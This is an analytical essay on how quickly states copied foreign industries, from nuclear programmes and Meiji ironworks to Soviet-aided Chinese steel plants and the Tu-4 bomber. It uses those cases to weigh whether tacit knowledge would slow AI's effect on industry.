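# How fast states have absorbed foreign industrial know-how, and what that shows about tacit knowledge as a barrier

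## What tacit knowledge is and how the speed of catch-up tests it

Tacit knowledge is skill or know-how that people use but have not written down, or cannot. Codified knowledge is knowledge recorded in drawings, manuals, patents, formulas or software. Making steel, ships or microchips takes both. A state that wants an industry its rivals already have can buy, license or steal the codified part, sometimes within months. The tacit part is harder to acquire. Enough states have tried, from Meiji Japan in the nineteenth century to China today, that we can measure how long it took them.

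Those measurements bear on the argument that tacit knowledge will keep AI from transforming industry quickly. AI systems learn largely from what people have recorded, so even a very capable AI with every document in the world would, on this argument, lack the know-how to make things. States that copied foreign industries were in a similar position, with plenty of documents (or a captured machine) but few people who had done the work. The comparison is imperfect, since even a poor state has workers who can do physical tasks and have some general industrial skill. But if such states caught up fast, tacit knowledge is a weak barrier, while slow catch-up may mean it is a strong one, unless money or politics held them back.

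### Polanyi's distinction and Collins's three kinds

The chemist turned philosopher Michael Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, began from the remark that "there are things that we know but cannot tell". A cyclist keeps her balance through a complex pattern of muscular acts, but may have no idea, or a wrong idea, of what they are. She relies on them while attending to the ride as a whole. If she turned her full attention to the separate movements, she would lose control of the ride, much as a batsman who looks at his bat spoils his stroke.

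Polanyi thought that tacit knowledge could be partly described. Motion studies can identify some of the movements in a skill, and this helps in training. They are always incomplete, because a learner who has mastered each movement must still work out how to combine them. Similarly, an instructor can explain and point, but a pupil who succeeds has discovered, through his own intelligent effort, something the instructor was unable to tell him.

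Polanyi meant his idea of tacit knowledge to apply to factories too. *Michael Polanyi and Technology* (Beira, 2026) notes that he co-owned several patents, and quotes what he wrote about cloth and steel in *Personal Knowledge* (1958). Both industries have extensive written procedures but still depend on "a measure of unspecifiable know-how" for efficient work and product quality.

Later writers disagree about whether such know-how can ever be turned into documents. As Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues (2026) describe in *Where Polanyi Meets Galois*, the management scholars Nonaka and Takeuchi treated tacit and explicit knowledge as two kinds of content that convert into each other, while Tsoukas objected that tacit knowledge is not content that can be converted. The disagreement matters to a state copying foreign industry because, if conversion works, it can write down what its first few skilled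 workers learn and train the rest from the manual.

The term "tacit knowledge" covers several things, which is part of the difficulty. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, the sociologist Harry Collins divides it into three kinds, and his publisher's page on Chicago Reference briefly defines them. An imaginary steelworks can illustrate each.

- Relational tacit knowledge is what people could describe if someone made the effort. The night shift knows that one furnace gauge reads high and corrects for it. Nobody has put this in the manual, though it would take a sentence.
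- Somatic tacit knowledge is what bodies can do and their owners cannot describe. A welder keeps a seam even by changing speed and angle as the metal flows, and could not list the changes.
- Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society or group, like the rules of a language. The works, its suppliers and its customers share a sense of which surface flaws justify stopping the line, and a newcomer picks it up by working among them.

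These kinds of tacit knowledge present a copyist with different problems. A foreman willing to talk could reveal the faulty gauge in a minute, and a few ruined batches would reveal it anyway. Welding takes months of practice, with or without a foreign instructor. Judgement about flaws depends on a whole community of producers and users, which the latecomer has to develop at home. Commoncog, a website about expertise, points out that people sometimes leave relational knowledge unsaid because they do not want to share it. A delay caused by a rival's secrecy is therefore easy to mistake for one caused by the difficulty of putting knowledge into words.

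### A strong claim and a weak one

The strong form of the claim that documents are not enough holds that know-how passes only between people who work together, so a state without willing teachers cannot acquire it. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2026) builds an economic model on roughly this assumption. In the model, outsiders can see how productive an expert is, but only people in close contact with the expert can learn the insights behind that productivity, and a novice who works beside the expert ends up with the same skill. Ide assumes this in order to study apprenticeship and does not present it as a finding about whole industries.

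In the weak form, teachers save time but a determined learner can do without them. MacKenzie and Spinardi, two researchers at the University of Edinburgh, describe this form in a newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* They write that some laboratory procedures are so particular that even an experienced scientist needs either face-to-face instruction or protracted trial and error, which means that trial and error can replace a teacher. For AI, the strong form would mean that a system needs cooperative human workers to learn from, and the weak form that it needs time and equipment for experiments.

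If the strong form is right, states with full drawings but no teachers should fail however much they spend, and succeed only after foreign engineers arrive. If the weak form is right, such states should succeed after a delay, which should be shorter if they have more money, urgency or experience in related work (economists call such experience absorptive capacity). If both are wrong and documents suffice, a copy should take a small fraction of the time the original took.

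One clear success without teachers is enough to refute the strong form for that product. The weak form is harder to refute because almost any delay fits it, so testing it requires a prediction of how long catch-up should take. MacKenzie and Spinardi's work suggests one. They argue that explicit knowledge can be copied, but tacit knowledge has to be re-created unless its holders pass it on in person, and that there is no reason in principle to expect re-creation to be easier than the original creation. If they are right, a copy should take about as long as the original.

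### Four ways to time a copy

The question "How long did it take?" has at least four answers. Suppose that a leading country runs its first Mark 1 engine in 1960, a Mark 2 in 1968 and a Mark 3 in 1976. In 1965 a second country obtains a Mark 1 and orders its engineers to copy it. Their copy runs in 1968, and the factory reaches its planned output, at the planned engine life, in 1973. The engineers get a Mark 2 running in 1981, but the government closes the programme in 1985 before they have a working Mark 3.

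| Measure | What it counts | The invented engine |
|---|---|---|
| Time to first working unit | Years from the decision to copy until one copy performs its basic function | 3 |
| Time to volume production | Years from the decision until regular output at the planned quantity and quality | 8 |
| Time to parity | Years from the decision until the product matches the best in use anywhere at that date | Never reached |
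| Lag left at the end | Years between the leader's reaching the latecomer's final level and the latecomer's reaching it | 13 |

A newspaper could fairly have reported in 1968 that the country had succeeded in three years, and a historian in 1985 that it had lost ground, because its lag behind the leader's engines had grown from eight years for its first copy to thirteen for its last.

The measures also depend on different skills. A small team of the country's best fitters can build a first unit by choosing the best parts and fixing each fault by hand. Volume production requires ordinary workers to get the same result routinely, so shop-floor know-how should matter most there. Parity requires the ability to design the next model without an example to work from. The final lag can also mislead, because a government may stop paying for a product that it can import.

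### Nuclear programmes as the first trial

The earliest direct use of catch-up speed to test for tacit knowledge seems to be MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, reprinted in MacKenzie (1996), *Knowing Machines*. They asked whether nuclear weapons could be "uninvented" if the people who design them retired without successors. One of their tests used the history of later weapons programmes. If explicit knowledge were sufficient, programmes that had the necessary materials and a good description of the first bomb should have found it straightforward to build their own.

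| Programme | Start to first test | Length | What it began with |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942–45 | 3 years | No earlier bomb to copy |
| Soviet Union | 1945–49 | 4 years | A spy's detailed description; no contact with the American designers |
| Britain | 1947–52 | 5 years | Staff who had worked on the American project, and a manual they wrote from memory |
| France | 1955–60 | 5 years | No known attempt to copy |
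| China | about 1955–64 | about 9 years | Soviet training and equipment; little help with the weapon itself |

None of the four followers reached a first working unit faster than the original developer, though all of them knew it could be done. Time to a first working unit is also the measure that most favors a copyist.

Staff numbers grew unexpectedly in each bomb programme. The first plan for Los Alamos, the wartime laboratory that designed the American bomb, provided for 43 people, including five secretaries. Less than three years later, the technical staff numbered about 3,000. Los Alamos was the first attempt, but the Soviet and British programmes also underestimated the staff they would need. When the head of the Soviet design team asked for 70 people, officials questioned why he needed so many, and he eventually needed many times that number. British planners in 1944 expected a research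 establishment of fewer than 400, reactors included. By the start of 1952, the programme had more than 5,000 non-industrial staff, over 1,000 of them working on the weapon alone. The French project employed more than 750 people in 1957, not counting plutonium production, and three times as many two years later. MacKenzie and Spinardi conclude that the later programmes had at least some of the character of independent reinvention.

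This is good evidence that documents are not enough, but it is also evidence against the strong form of the tacit-knowledge claim. The Soviet Union, France and China all appear to have succeeded without extensive personal contact with an earlier design team. Britain had more than twenty people back from Los Alamos and took a year longer than the Soviet Union.

The next step, from a first atomic test to a first thermonuclear one, went differently. It took the United States seven years, the Soviet Union four, Britain five, China three and France eight. Once a country had an organisation that could do this kind of work, it could move faster than the United States had.

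One objection is that money and materials set the pace. Each of these states had to produce fissile material as well as design a weapon, and the Soviet Union did so in a country wrecked by war. MacKenzie and Spinardi raise this objection themselves, conceding that nobody can know how long the design work would have taken with the material already in hand, and that urgency, funds and equipment all affect the dates. They think the durations cannot support any statement of the form "it takes x years". They add that in Britain, other government bodies obstructed the release of skilled staff, a delay that had nothing to do with the limits of written knowledge.

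In one case, getting materials was almost no obstacle. In September 1952 the United States opened a second weapons laboratory, Livermore, which could draw on the national stock of material and whose cleared staff could read everything that Los Alamos had recorded. Its first successful test came two and a half years later, in March 1955, after several failures. But Livermore had deliberately chosen not to copy Los Alamos, so I would not call the delay strong support for the weak form. The delay was partly due to Livermore's ambition and partly to bad relations between the two laboratories.

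### What a list of durations leaves out

MacKenzie and Spinardi's table covers only programmes that worked. Famous copies are nearly always successful, and an industry that never got going has no first flight or first chip whose date can be recorded. Leaving out the failures is a serious omission because the strong form, if it is true anywhere, would show up in them.

The political scientist Jacques Hymans counted failed attempts to build nuclear weapons as well as successful ones. According to a roundtable on his book at the International Security Studies Forum (ISSF), he found that all seven states that sought a nuclear weapon between the 1940s and the 1960s got one, in seven years on average. Since 1970, the average time has risen to seventeen years and only three of ten attempts have succeeded, so a list of successes alone would leave out the other seven.

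Early nuclear weapons projects were quicker and failed less often than recent ones, and the pattern holds under other ways of coding the cases. Hymans (2013) argues in *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation* that the reverse should have happened if technical difficulty drove the outcomes, which counts as evidence against tacit knowledge as the main cause of delay. More of the relevant knowledge was in print by the 1980s than in the 1940s, and more of the equipment was for sale, so a growing shortage of know-how is an unlikely explanation. Hymans blames bad management, especially political interference with scientists, while others point to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Iraq's programme, which seems to have begun in the mid-1970s and had not succeeded by 1991, fits several explanations. Iraq bought a great deal of foreign equipment, lacked skilled people, and lost a reactor to an Israeli air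 raid in 1981.

A second weakness is that the choice of start date can determine whether a copy looks slower or faster than the original. China's programme took roughly nine years according to MacKenzie and Spinardi's table, but about five according to a review of Hymans's book by Carnegie Endowment (2013). Nobody disputes that the test took place in 1964, so the two sources must be using different start dates. The Soviet programme took four years if counted from 1945, when the full effort began, and eight if counted from September 1941, when Soviet intelligence first learnt of the Western research.

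Finally, most latecomers had help, and the total is hard to measure because it came in different forms. The Soviet Union supplied China with a reactor and trained thousands of its engineers. American officials have said that China later gave Pakistan a complete, tested design, and that the Pakistanis still needed several years to master it. Of these cases, the Soviet bomb project comes closest to a clean test of what documents can do without teachers, but it somewhat overstates their value because their readers were among the best physicists in Europe.

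## Foreign experts and purchased factories: Meiji Japan, the early Soviet Union and 1950s China

Most of the bomb programmes had no one who had built a bomb before. In civilian industry, a government with money could usually hire foreign engineers or order a turnkey plant, which a foreign supplier designs, equips and starts up before handing it over. Japan, the Soviet Union and China all did this on a large scale. In Japan and China, some plants received machines without enough teaching or lost their teachers early, so it is possible to see what the teachers added.

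### Hired foreigners and the Tomioka silk mill

The Meiji government, which took power in Japan in 1868, hired about 2,400 foreigners as instructors and advisers, according to *Codification, Technology Absorption, and the Globalization of the Industrial Revolution* (Juhász, Sakabe and Weinstein, 2025). They worked 9,506 person-years in total, or about four years each. Native English speakers supplied 59 percent of that time, French and Belgian staff 17 percent and Germans 13 percent. More than half of their time went to schools and colleges, or to the ministries that built railways, telegraphs and waterworks. A purchasing agent for the previous government had already argued that Japan should bring home "a live machine", meaning an instructor, along with the equipment.

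Foreign experts' pay in Meiji Japan came to about 2 percent of all government spending in 1876, and in 1879 it equalled two-thirds of the public works budget. The government therefore had good reason to replace them, and hiring had peaked by 1875. At the Imperial College of Engineering, founded in 1871 under a young Scottish engineer, Henry Dyer, students read British manuals in English and spent long periods working in mines and companies. The state also sent about a hundred officials and students overseas for two years on the Iwakura Mission of 1871.

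The arrangement worked as planned at the Tomioka silk mill, north-west of Tokyo. Paul Brunat, a French silk expert, chose the site and ordered French reeling machines adapted to Japanese workers and the damp climate. Frenchwomen taught the first Japanese reelers. The mill opened in October 1872, and Japanese managers ran it after Brunat's contract expired at the end of 1875. It often lost money but did better as a school, because women who had trained there went on to teach in other mills. Japan already had a large hand-reeling trade, so the French were adding to skills that many of these women's families had practised for generations.

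### Iron at Kamaishi and Yawata

Japan had an early success in ironmaking without foreign teachers. *Japanese Steel Engineers* (Yoneyama, 1999) reports that engineers who had learned Western methods only from books could design, build and run Western-style furnaces. Oshima Takato, who had trained in medicine, translated a foreign book on ironworking and made iron in such a furnace at Kamaishi, in northern Japan. Nippon Steel dates this to 1 December 1857. The strong form of the tacit-knowledge claim is therefore false for small furnaces.

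Large furnaces went badly, even with foreign engineers on site.

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1875 | The state starts building a works at Kamaishi with two British-type furnaces of 25 tons a day |
| 1880 | The works is complete, but breaks down repeatedly |
| 1882 | A trial with coke fails, and the state gives up soon afterwards |
| 1887 | Tanaka Chobei, a merchant, founds a private ironworks on the site after many trials with small furnaces |
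| 1893 | A repaired 25-ton furnace runs on coke |
| 1896 | The state founds the Yawata works in southern Japan |
| February 1901 | Yawata's German-designed furnace, rated at 160 tons a day, starts up |
| 1902 | The furnace shuts down |
| 1904 | A second start fails; after a redesign, production resumes in July |
| 1910 | Yawata becomes profitable |

At Kamaishi, the government overruled local experts who had advised starting small and scaling up. *The Growth of Iron & Steel Industry in Japan* attributes the failure of the 1882 trial to inadequate study of the coke. Tanaka then followed the local experts' advice and used furnaces of five or six tons. His workers needed 22 months and 49 trial runs to get the process right.

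*Background of the technology transfer failure at Kamaishi iron mill* offers a rival explanation for the state's failure. It argues that nobody had properly studied the market, that demand for the iron was too low, and that the works was running up large losses. It also argues that an engineer deliberately blocked the furnace with raw ore so that the closure would look like a technical breakdown. If that is right, one of the best-known failures of technology transfer in Japan was partly commercial, which is a reason for caution in using such failures as evidence that tacit knowledge is hard to transfer.

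Yawata had a better plant and a more certain customer, since the state railways needed rails. The German firm Gutehoffnungshütte designed and equipped the furnace, which ran for about a year and a half. Government of Japan (2018) attributes the stoppage to too little money, faults in construction and poor operation. Much of the technical trouble came from the coke, which was made from the available coal and was too weak for a furnace of that size. Coke fuels a blast furnace, but it also holds up the ore above it so that hot gas can pass through. A bigger furnace carries a heavier load and so needs stronger coke.

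According to the Japanese government, the German engineers had gone home by the time the Japanese staff attempted the repair. Others say the works dismissed all but one of them. Keeping them might not have solved the problem. They knew how to run a furnace on German coke, but no one knew how this furnace would behave on Japanese coke, so someone had to find out by experiment.

Noro Kageyoshi, a metallurgist who had helped to get coke working at Kamaishi, investigated the failure at Yawata, altered the furnace and had it running within months. *Iron and Steel* observes that Yawata's technical failures closely resembled those at Kamaishi, so the state had repeated an expensive mistake when the man who knew the remedy was available. Noro had sat on the commission that planned Yawata, but lost his place because he thought the plan too hurried. I think at least part of the three-year delay had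 institutional causes.

Yawata took five years from its founding to produce its first iron, eight to reach steady production and fourteen to make a profit. Its workforce shrank and grew with the furnace's operation. Shimizu's *The Establishment of the State-Owned Yawata Steel Works (2)* gives 2,283 workers in 1901, 1,729 in 1903 and 6,155 in 1905, when the war with Russia had raised demand for steel. German engineers had also designed the factory buildings. According to Hirakida's *Design and Construction of Factory Architecture in the Dawn of Domestic Steel*, Japanese engineers first designed and built a steel building of their own, using Japanese steel, in 1909. By then the works dominated the home market, and the Columbia Center on Sustainable Investment puts its share of Japan's steel at about 85 percent up to the First World War.

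### How much the translated books did

Oshima's book was rare. Juhász and colleagues searched library catalogues for books in 33 languages on technology, industry, commerce and agriculture. They found that in 1870, 84 percent were in English, French, German or Italian, and only 71 books were in Arabic. Between 1500 and 1860, translators put just eight Western technical books into Japanese.

One obstacle was that Japanese had no words for much of the new machinery, and translators needed to agree on new ones. A government institute produced an English–Japanese dictionary in 1862, and a much larger one with more technical terms followed in 1871. Translators built words from Chinese characters that educated readers already knew. "Telegraph" became *denshin*, from the characters for "electric" and "message". The state paid for most of the translating. Of the people known to have translated technical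 books between 1870 and 1885, 74 percent were government employees. The National Diet Library's holdings of technical books in Japanese grew from 706 in 1880 to 2,823 in 1890, and by 1900 the number of translated Western titles had reached 608.

Japan's exports changed at about the same time. Manufactures were roughly a quarter of exports until 1883, then rose to around 60 percent by 1896. To test whether the books had anything to do with it, Juhász and colleagues needed to know which industries had most to gain from written British technology. They took 460 English-language technical manuals, sorted them by industry and compared their wording with summaries of British patents from 1780 to 1852. The comparison uses cosine similarity:

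score = (P · M) / (‖P‖ × ‖M‖)

Here P is a list of numbers recording how heavily the patents use each word or two-word phrase, with common terms counting for less, and M is the same list for one industry's manuals. The top line multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results, and the bottom line corrects for their size. A score of 0 means no shared vocabulary and 1 means identical proportions. Textile yarn, where British inventors had done a great deal, scores highest at 0.146. Spices score about 0.007, as does lead, which British inventors had done very little to improve.

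Japanese industries with high scores grew faster, but only once the books existed, as would be expected if written knowledge mattered. Between the early 1880s and the late 1900s, an industry's exports grew 12 percentage points a year faster, and its productivity 1.2 points faster, for each standard deviation increase in its score. From 1875 to 1880, before most of the translations, industries with higher scores grew more slowly. The relationship between score and growth was about zero by 1890 and clearly positive from 1895. High-scoring industries showed no such gain in other poor countries, which had few technical books in their own languages.

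The evidence is weaker on timing and in the comparison with other countries. Regions that spoke one of the four book-rich languages did better in high-score industries than other regions did, as the theory predicts. But adding their two coefficients gives a net gain of under one percentage point a year, compared with twelve for Japan. Juhász and colleagues suggest that Japan had more to learn. The scores also explain only about a ninth of the variation in export growth across 71 Japanese industries.

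The study's evidence on timing rules out reforms that should have had their effect by 1875 or grown steadily. It less easily rules out the effect of graduates from the new engineering colleges, who started work in numbers at around the time the books appeared and were the people best able to use them. Juhász and colleagues cite research finding that Japanese cotton mills with at least one college-trained engineer in the 1890s had more spindles, higher productivity and better returns. The evidence therefore fits the view that books were necessary better than the view that they were enough, and Juhász and colleagues claim only that they were necessary. They point out that China had about 1,000 technical books in 1950 and over 30,000 by the early 1960s, yet income per person barely changed, and they blame Mao's policies for this.

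Cotton is the best-documented industry. Japan had no modern cotton mills in 1870, but by 1910 its mills got 96 percent of the British output per unit of capital in spinning and 98 percent in weaving. This is a serious problem for the view that written knowledge is a minor part of industrial skill.

### Stalingrad and the American factories

The Soviet Union's First Five-Year Plan, begun in 1928, relied on American factory design. Albert Kahn's Detroit firm, which had designed plants for Ford, was hired to design the Stalingrad tractor works in 1929 and became consulting architect to Soviet industry in 1930. Its engineers in Moscow worked alongside Soviet draughtsmen, who learned the firm's standard methods. The arrangement ended in 1932, when the two sides failed to agree on new terms.

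In May 1929 Ford agreed to provide drawings, patents and technical help for a car plant at Nizhny Novgorod, and to train Soviet engineers at its own factories, in return for large Soviet purchases of its vehicles and parts. The plant opened in January 1932 to make the Model A car and a truck based on it. Ford replaced the Model A in America that spring. Soviet planners modeled the Magnitogorsk steelworks in the Urals on the giant plant at Gary, Indiana, and hired an American company, McKee, to design it. The first blast furnace started in early 1932, and steelmaking followed in 1933.

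The Stalingrad tractor works had American machinery, an American design and several hundred American staff. Its first tractor came off the line on 17 June 1930. The works was designed to make 144 tractors a day, but from July to September it made only 43 in total, against a target of 2,000. Some of these reportedly began to fall apart after about 70 hours of use. Many workers had come straight from the villages and had never used a machine tool, and Soviet mills struggled to supply the grades of steel that the design required. The works first made 144 tractors in a day in April 1932, 22 months after it opened.

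The plant started badly, but the delay was not long. Workers in Stalingrad began with almost no experience of mass production, and in under two years, with foreigners beside them, they were running one of the larger tractor plants in the world. It is harder to say how much of the 22 months they spent learning and how much they spent waiting for steel.

The Soviet state also hired many foreign workers. *The Effect of Western Technology on Soviet Industrial Development* studies more than 5,000 North American specialists who went to Karelia, on the Finnish border, in the early 1930s. Most were ethnic Finns on two-year contracts, and part of their job was to train skilled foremen for the wood industry.

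### Chinese steel plants with and without teachers

The effects of machines and teaching are hard to separate in these cases because a government that buys both usually gives both to its most promising factories, though in China an accident separated the two.

In the 1950s the Soviet Union agreed to help China build a set of industrial complexes known as the 156 Projects, of which 139 went ahead. Twenty were steel complexes, with 304 plants in total. Each plant was meant to duplicate a Soviet one and was to receive Soviet machinery, and Soviet experts were to spend about three years training the staff. Almost everything ran late because fires, floods and railway accidents destroyed equipment on the Soviet side, the experts first had to learn to use furnaces that were new to them, and their translators were slow to learn Chinese. The plants started up with old Chinese equipment while they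 waited. Then the alliance broke down, and in July 1960 the Soviet Union withdrew its experts and stopped its deliveries.

Giorcelli and Li (2026), in *Technology Transfer and Early Industrial Development*, followed all 304 plants to 2000. By the Sino-Soviet break, 98 had received both machines and training, 91 had machines only and 115 had neither. Three plants meant to copy the same works in Stalingrad show how arbitrarily plants fell into these groups. Baotou got its blast furnace and its experts, while Tangshan got an identical furnace but its experts had to go home before reaching it. A fire destroyed the furnace intended for Taiyuan. An American specialist who visited in the early 1960s found systematic quality control and good steel at Baotou. At Tangshan he found enormous quantities of scrap and workers who "were copying Soviet designs and products without thinking".

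The method compares each plant's output with its own earlier record and with the other groups in the same year. This works only if the groups would otherwise have developed alike. Giorcelli and Li show that the groups had similar output, staff and productivity before the transfers, similar trends over the five years leading up to them, and similar government quotas and supplies afterwards.

Soviet machines alone made no detectable difference for two years. By the seventh year, plants that had received only machines were producing 12 percent more steel than plants with no Soviet help, but the advantage then shrank and had disappeared after 20 years. Plants that also received training produced 7.9 percent more than the machines-only plants after two years, 19.1 percent more after 20 and 48.7 percent more after 40. The 40-year gap amounts to only about 1 percent of extra growth a year.

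Some of the training covered small routines. Soviet experts taught a method of sampling molten iron that cut the time needed to determine its composition from 50 minutes to two, so workers could correct a batch before it was finished. They also taught regular maintenance. The trained plants had fewer unexpected stoppages and 7 to 16 percent less scrap than the machines-only plants.

I think it would be a mistake to treat the extra 48.7 percent as a measure of tacit knowledge, because a good deal of what the experts taught was in textbooks. The engineers' courses included mathematics, physics and chemistry, and the supervisors studied statistics and planning. The departing experts also took technical materials with them, so some untrained plants may have lacked documents as well as teachers. The study cannot separate the effect of skills that only a teacher could pass on from that of lessons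 a manual might have covered. Its data come from a command economy in which managers had reasons to exaggerate, though Giorcelli and Li used internal reports that other plants checked, and found the same pattern in records of equipment and exports.

This evidence also counts against the strong form of the tacit-knowledge claim. Plants that received only machines made more steel than neighbouring plants for over a decade, without teachers and under a Western embargo.

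### What comes with a plant

The buyer of a factory gets the seller's best solution to a problem at one point in time. The layout, machine settings and order of operations contain a lot of knowledge that the buyer's staff can benefit from without understanding it, which is why Tangshan could make steel at all.

A purchased factory is designed for the seller's conditions. Yawata's furnace suited German coke, and the machines at Stalingrad suited American steel and workers used to machine tools. Someone has to adapt the plant or its surroundings, and that work usually starts after the purchase. A buyer can pay for help by keeping the supplier's engineers longer or, as Chinese chipmakers have done, by hiring experienced people individually.

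By the late 1960s continuous casting, which turns molten metal directly into slabs, had made the Soviet equipment in China obsolete. Plants that had received Soviet training as well as machines were much more likely to adopt it, and to develop their own version of the basic oxygen process, in which a blast of oxygen burns the carbon out of the iron. Plants that had received only machines were no more likely to do either than plants that had never had Soviet help. Lack of money does not seem to explain the difference. All three groups kept similar shares of their profits, and Giorcelli and Li calculate that about six years of these retained profits would have covered the cost of major improvements. The trained plants had research laboratories, which the Soviet programme had encouraged, and ran their own schools for technicians. After China opened to trade in 1978, they bought 17 percent less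 foreign machinery than the machines-only plants to replace existing equipment, and 20 percent more to add to it.

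## The Soviet copy of the B-29 bomber

The Soviet engineers who built the Tu-4 heavy bomber between 1945 and 1947 had no foreign engineers working beside them, unlike the people who would run the plants at Stalingrad and Baotou. They copied it from American B-29s that had made emergency landings on Soviet territory during the Second World War. The B-29 was the most advanced bomber of its day, with pressurised crew compartments and remotely aimed guns. The B-29 program cost the United States about $3 billion, more than the Manhattan Project, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Carbon Copy Bomber* (2009).

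### From the first landing to service

The Soviet government asked for B-29s under Lend-Lease, the American programme of military aid, and Washington refused. On 29 July 1944 a crew returning from a raid on Manchuria landed a B-29 called *Ramp Tramp* near Vladivostok. The Soviet Union had a neutrality pact with Japan, so it interned the crew and the aircraft. Another B-29 crashed in August after its crew bailed out, and two more landed in November. The airmen went home through Iran, but the Soviets kept the aircraft.

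The fullest account of what followed is Smithsonian magazine's *Made in the U.S.S.R*, by Von Hardesty, a curator at the National Air and Space Museum. Hardesty drew heavily on Leonid Kerber, an equipment specialist who worked under the chief designer, Andrei Tupolev. Kerber was writing Tupolev's biography, so the parts of the story that emphasize Tupolev's cleverness should be read with some caution.

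| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January–July 1945 | Soviet navy pilots test the interned B-29s |
| 22 June 1945 | Stalin's government orders a copy, with a two-year deadline |
| 10 July 1945 | Tupolev inspects the aircraft his team will take apart |
| April 1946 | The Kazan factory receives the production drawings |
| 27 November 1946 | The Tu-70, an airliner version, flies |
| 28 February 1947 | The first copy leaves the Kazan factory |
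| 19 May 1947 | The first copy flies |
| 3 August 1947 | Three copies and the Tu-70 fly over the Moscow air show |
| 1948 | The first Tu-4s enter service; Kazan builds 17 |
| 1949 | Two factories build 161, and regiments become fully operational |

The Tu-70 flew six months before the bomber, but it does not count as the first working copy. According to Ingenium's *An American in Moscow*, a two-part article from Canada's national science museums, Tupolev's team joined a fuselage of its own design to the wings and tail of the B-29 it had dismantled. The Tu-70 mainly affected Western observers at the air show, who could explain three bombers as the interned B-29s but could not explain a fourth aircraft.

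### Slow or fast?

The Soviet Union produced its first working copy 23 months after the order and reached volume production in about four years. The output figures in the table come from archival records cited by Nuclear Companion, a website on nuclear history. They show production rising to 312 aircraft in 1950 and 421 in 1951, and they add up to 1,296 by 1953, while most accounts give 847. The difference barely affects the timing, since the lower total also fits a programme that reached full output around 1949.

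The Tu-4 never caught up with the most advanced foreign bombers. Germany had used jet bombers during the war, and an American one, the XB-45, flew two months before the Tu-4 did. The B-29 had first flown in September 1942, four years and eight months before the Tu-4, and had entered service about five years before it.

The 23 months, which writers usually present as a marvel, look more ordinary compared with Boeing's own record. The US Army ordered the first B-29 prototypes in August 1940.

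| | B-29 | Tu-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Order | August 1940 | June 1945 |
| First flight | September 1942 | May 1947 |
| Months from order to first flight | 25 | 23 |
| First combat, or full operation | June 1944 | Mid-1949 |
| Months from order to combat or full operation | 45 | About 48 |

These durations match what we would expect from MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument about re-creating tacit knowledge. The match is partly luck, because differences between the two programmes affect the comparison in opposite directions. The first Tu-4 came from a factory already equipped for mass production, while Boeing's first aircraft was a prototype, so the Soviet programme was further along at its first flight. The United States sent the B-29 into combat with serious faults because it was at war, while the Soviet air force could wait. Soviet industry also started out behind American industry.

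A better test of how much time copying saved is how long a Soviet design would have taken. Tupolev was already working on one, Samolet 64 ("Aircraft 64"), which Stalin cancelled when he ordered the copy. According to Ingenium, Soviet commanders did not expect a heavy bomber of their own to enter service until the early 1950s. On that estimate, the copy saved a few years at most.

### Stalin's order for an exact copy

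Tupolev at first thought copying the B-29 was foolhardy and believed his own design could beat it on range and payload, but Stalin wanted an exact copy. Hardesty's explanation is that one change to the design would have led to many others, since a heavier pump needs a stronger bracket, which may no longer fit its bay.

Copying a design exactly, like buying a factory, also saves engineers a lot of thought. They do not need to know why a bracket has a certain shape if they can reproduce it in the same metal.

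Tupolev's team copied even trivial details, including a repair patch on the fuselage and the exact interior paint scheme, because Lavrenty Beria, the head of the secret police, was watching their work. Stalin had already jailed Tupolev once, on an absurd charge of helping the Germans design a fighter. Kerber told Hardesty that copying such details protected the team from being accused of ignoring Stalin's instructions. According to Mike's Research (2023), a hobbyist's website, engineers even needed a senior general's permission to use Soviet parachutes. Stories that they copied battle damage on the wings are exaggerated.

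### Taking the aircraft apart

Engineers dismantled one of the three airworthy B-29s, the *General H. H. Arnold Special*, in a Moscow hangar. Of the other two, they kept *Ding Hao!* on the ground as a reference and flew *Ramp Tramp* to collect performance data and train crews. They took spare parts from the B-29 that had crashed.

Soviet engineers took the *Arnold Special* apart in the reverse of Boeing's assembly order. They numbered, measured, weighed, photographed and described every part, and analysed its materials. A design team then took charge of reproducing each part. Some materials were harder to identify and make than the shapes, especially American plastics, synthetic fabrics and lubricants.

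Accounts disagree about how many drawings the Soviets made. Mike's Research, like many popular histories, gives 105,000. Hardesty gives 105,000 parts and 40,000 drawings, and CBS News' *Piece By Piece*, a report on the 2001 release of his research, gives the same numbers. Someone seems to have mistaken the number of parts for the number of drawings, and others repeated the error. Both reports of 40,000 drawings rely on Hardesty's research, so the figure has only one source, but it is believable. Hardesty mentions a thousand draughtsmen, and the drawings reached Kazan nine months after Tupolev's first inspection, so each draughtsman would have had to finish about one drawing a week.

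To get the parts made, Tupolev also had to coordinate about 64 design bureaus and over 900 factories and research institutes. To avoid chasing suppliers himself, he persuaded Anastas Mikoyan, a deputy head of the government, to have each ministry name a senior official who would answer to Beria for late or shoddy parts. Two floors of the design bureau held a display of every major component, with its deadline and the name of the manager responsible, and telephone lines ran to the factories. In the busiest periods, some workers got one day off a month. The arrangement worked well enough that Sergei Korolev later used it in the Soviet space programme.

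Soviet engineers could learn little from the aircraft about how Boeing's factories worked. Managers at Kazan had to equip the plant with new templates, jigs and machine tools, and teach thousands of workers new skills. Soviet factories had often turned good prototypes into poor production aircraft. They had built over 30,000 of the simple, sturdy Il-2 attack aircraft with largely unskilled labour, but the Tu-4 was much harder to build.

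### Parts that resisted copying

The aluminium skin was the first part the Soviets could not copy exactly. Much of the B-29's skin was 1/16 of an inch (1.5875 millimetres) thick, and Soviet mills could not produce that thickness. Thicker metric sheet throughout would have made the bomber too heavy (1.8-millimetre sheet weighs 13 percent more), while thinner sheet might have failed. Engineers therefore calculated the load on each part and chose sheet between 0.8 and 1.8 millimetres thick to suit it. The Tu-4 was only about 1 percent, or some 340 kilograms, heavier than the B-29. Mike's Research adds that the Soviets relaxed their official strength margins to avoid further redesign, which helped keep the weight down.

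This part of the work relied on codified knowledge. The methods for calculating stress in a panel were in textbooks, and Soviet engineers had used them for years. They could copy Boeing's panel designs from the B-29, but they needed these methods whenever a design did not suit their materials.

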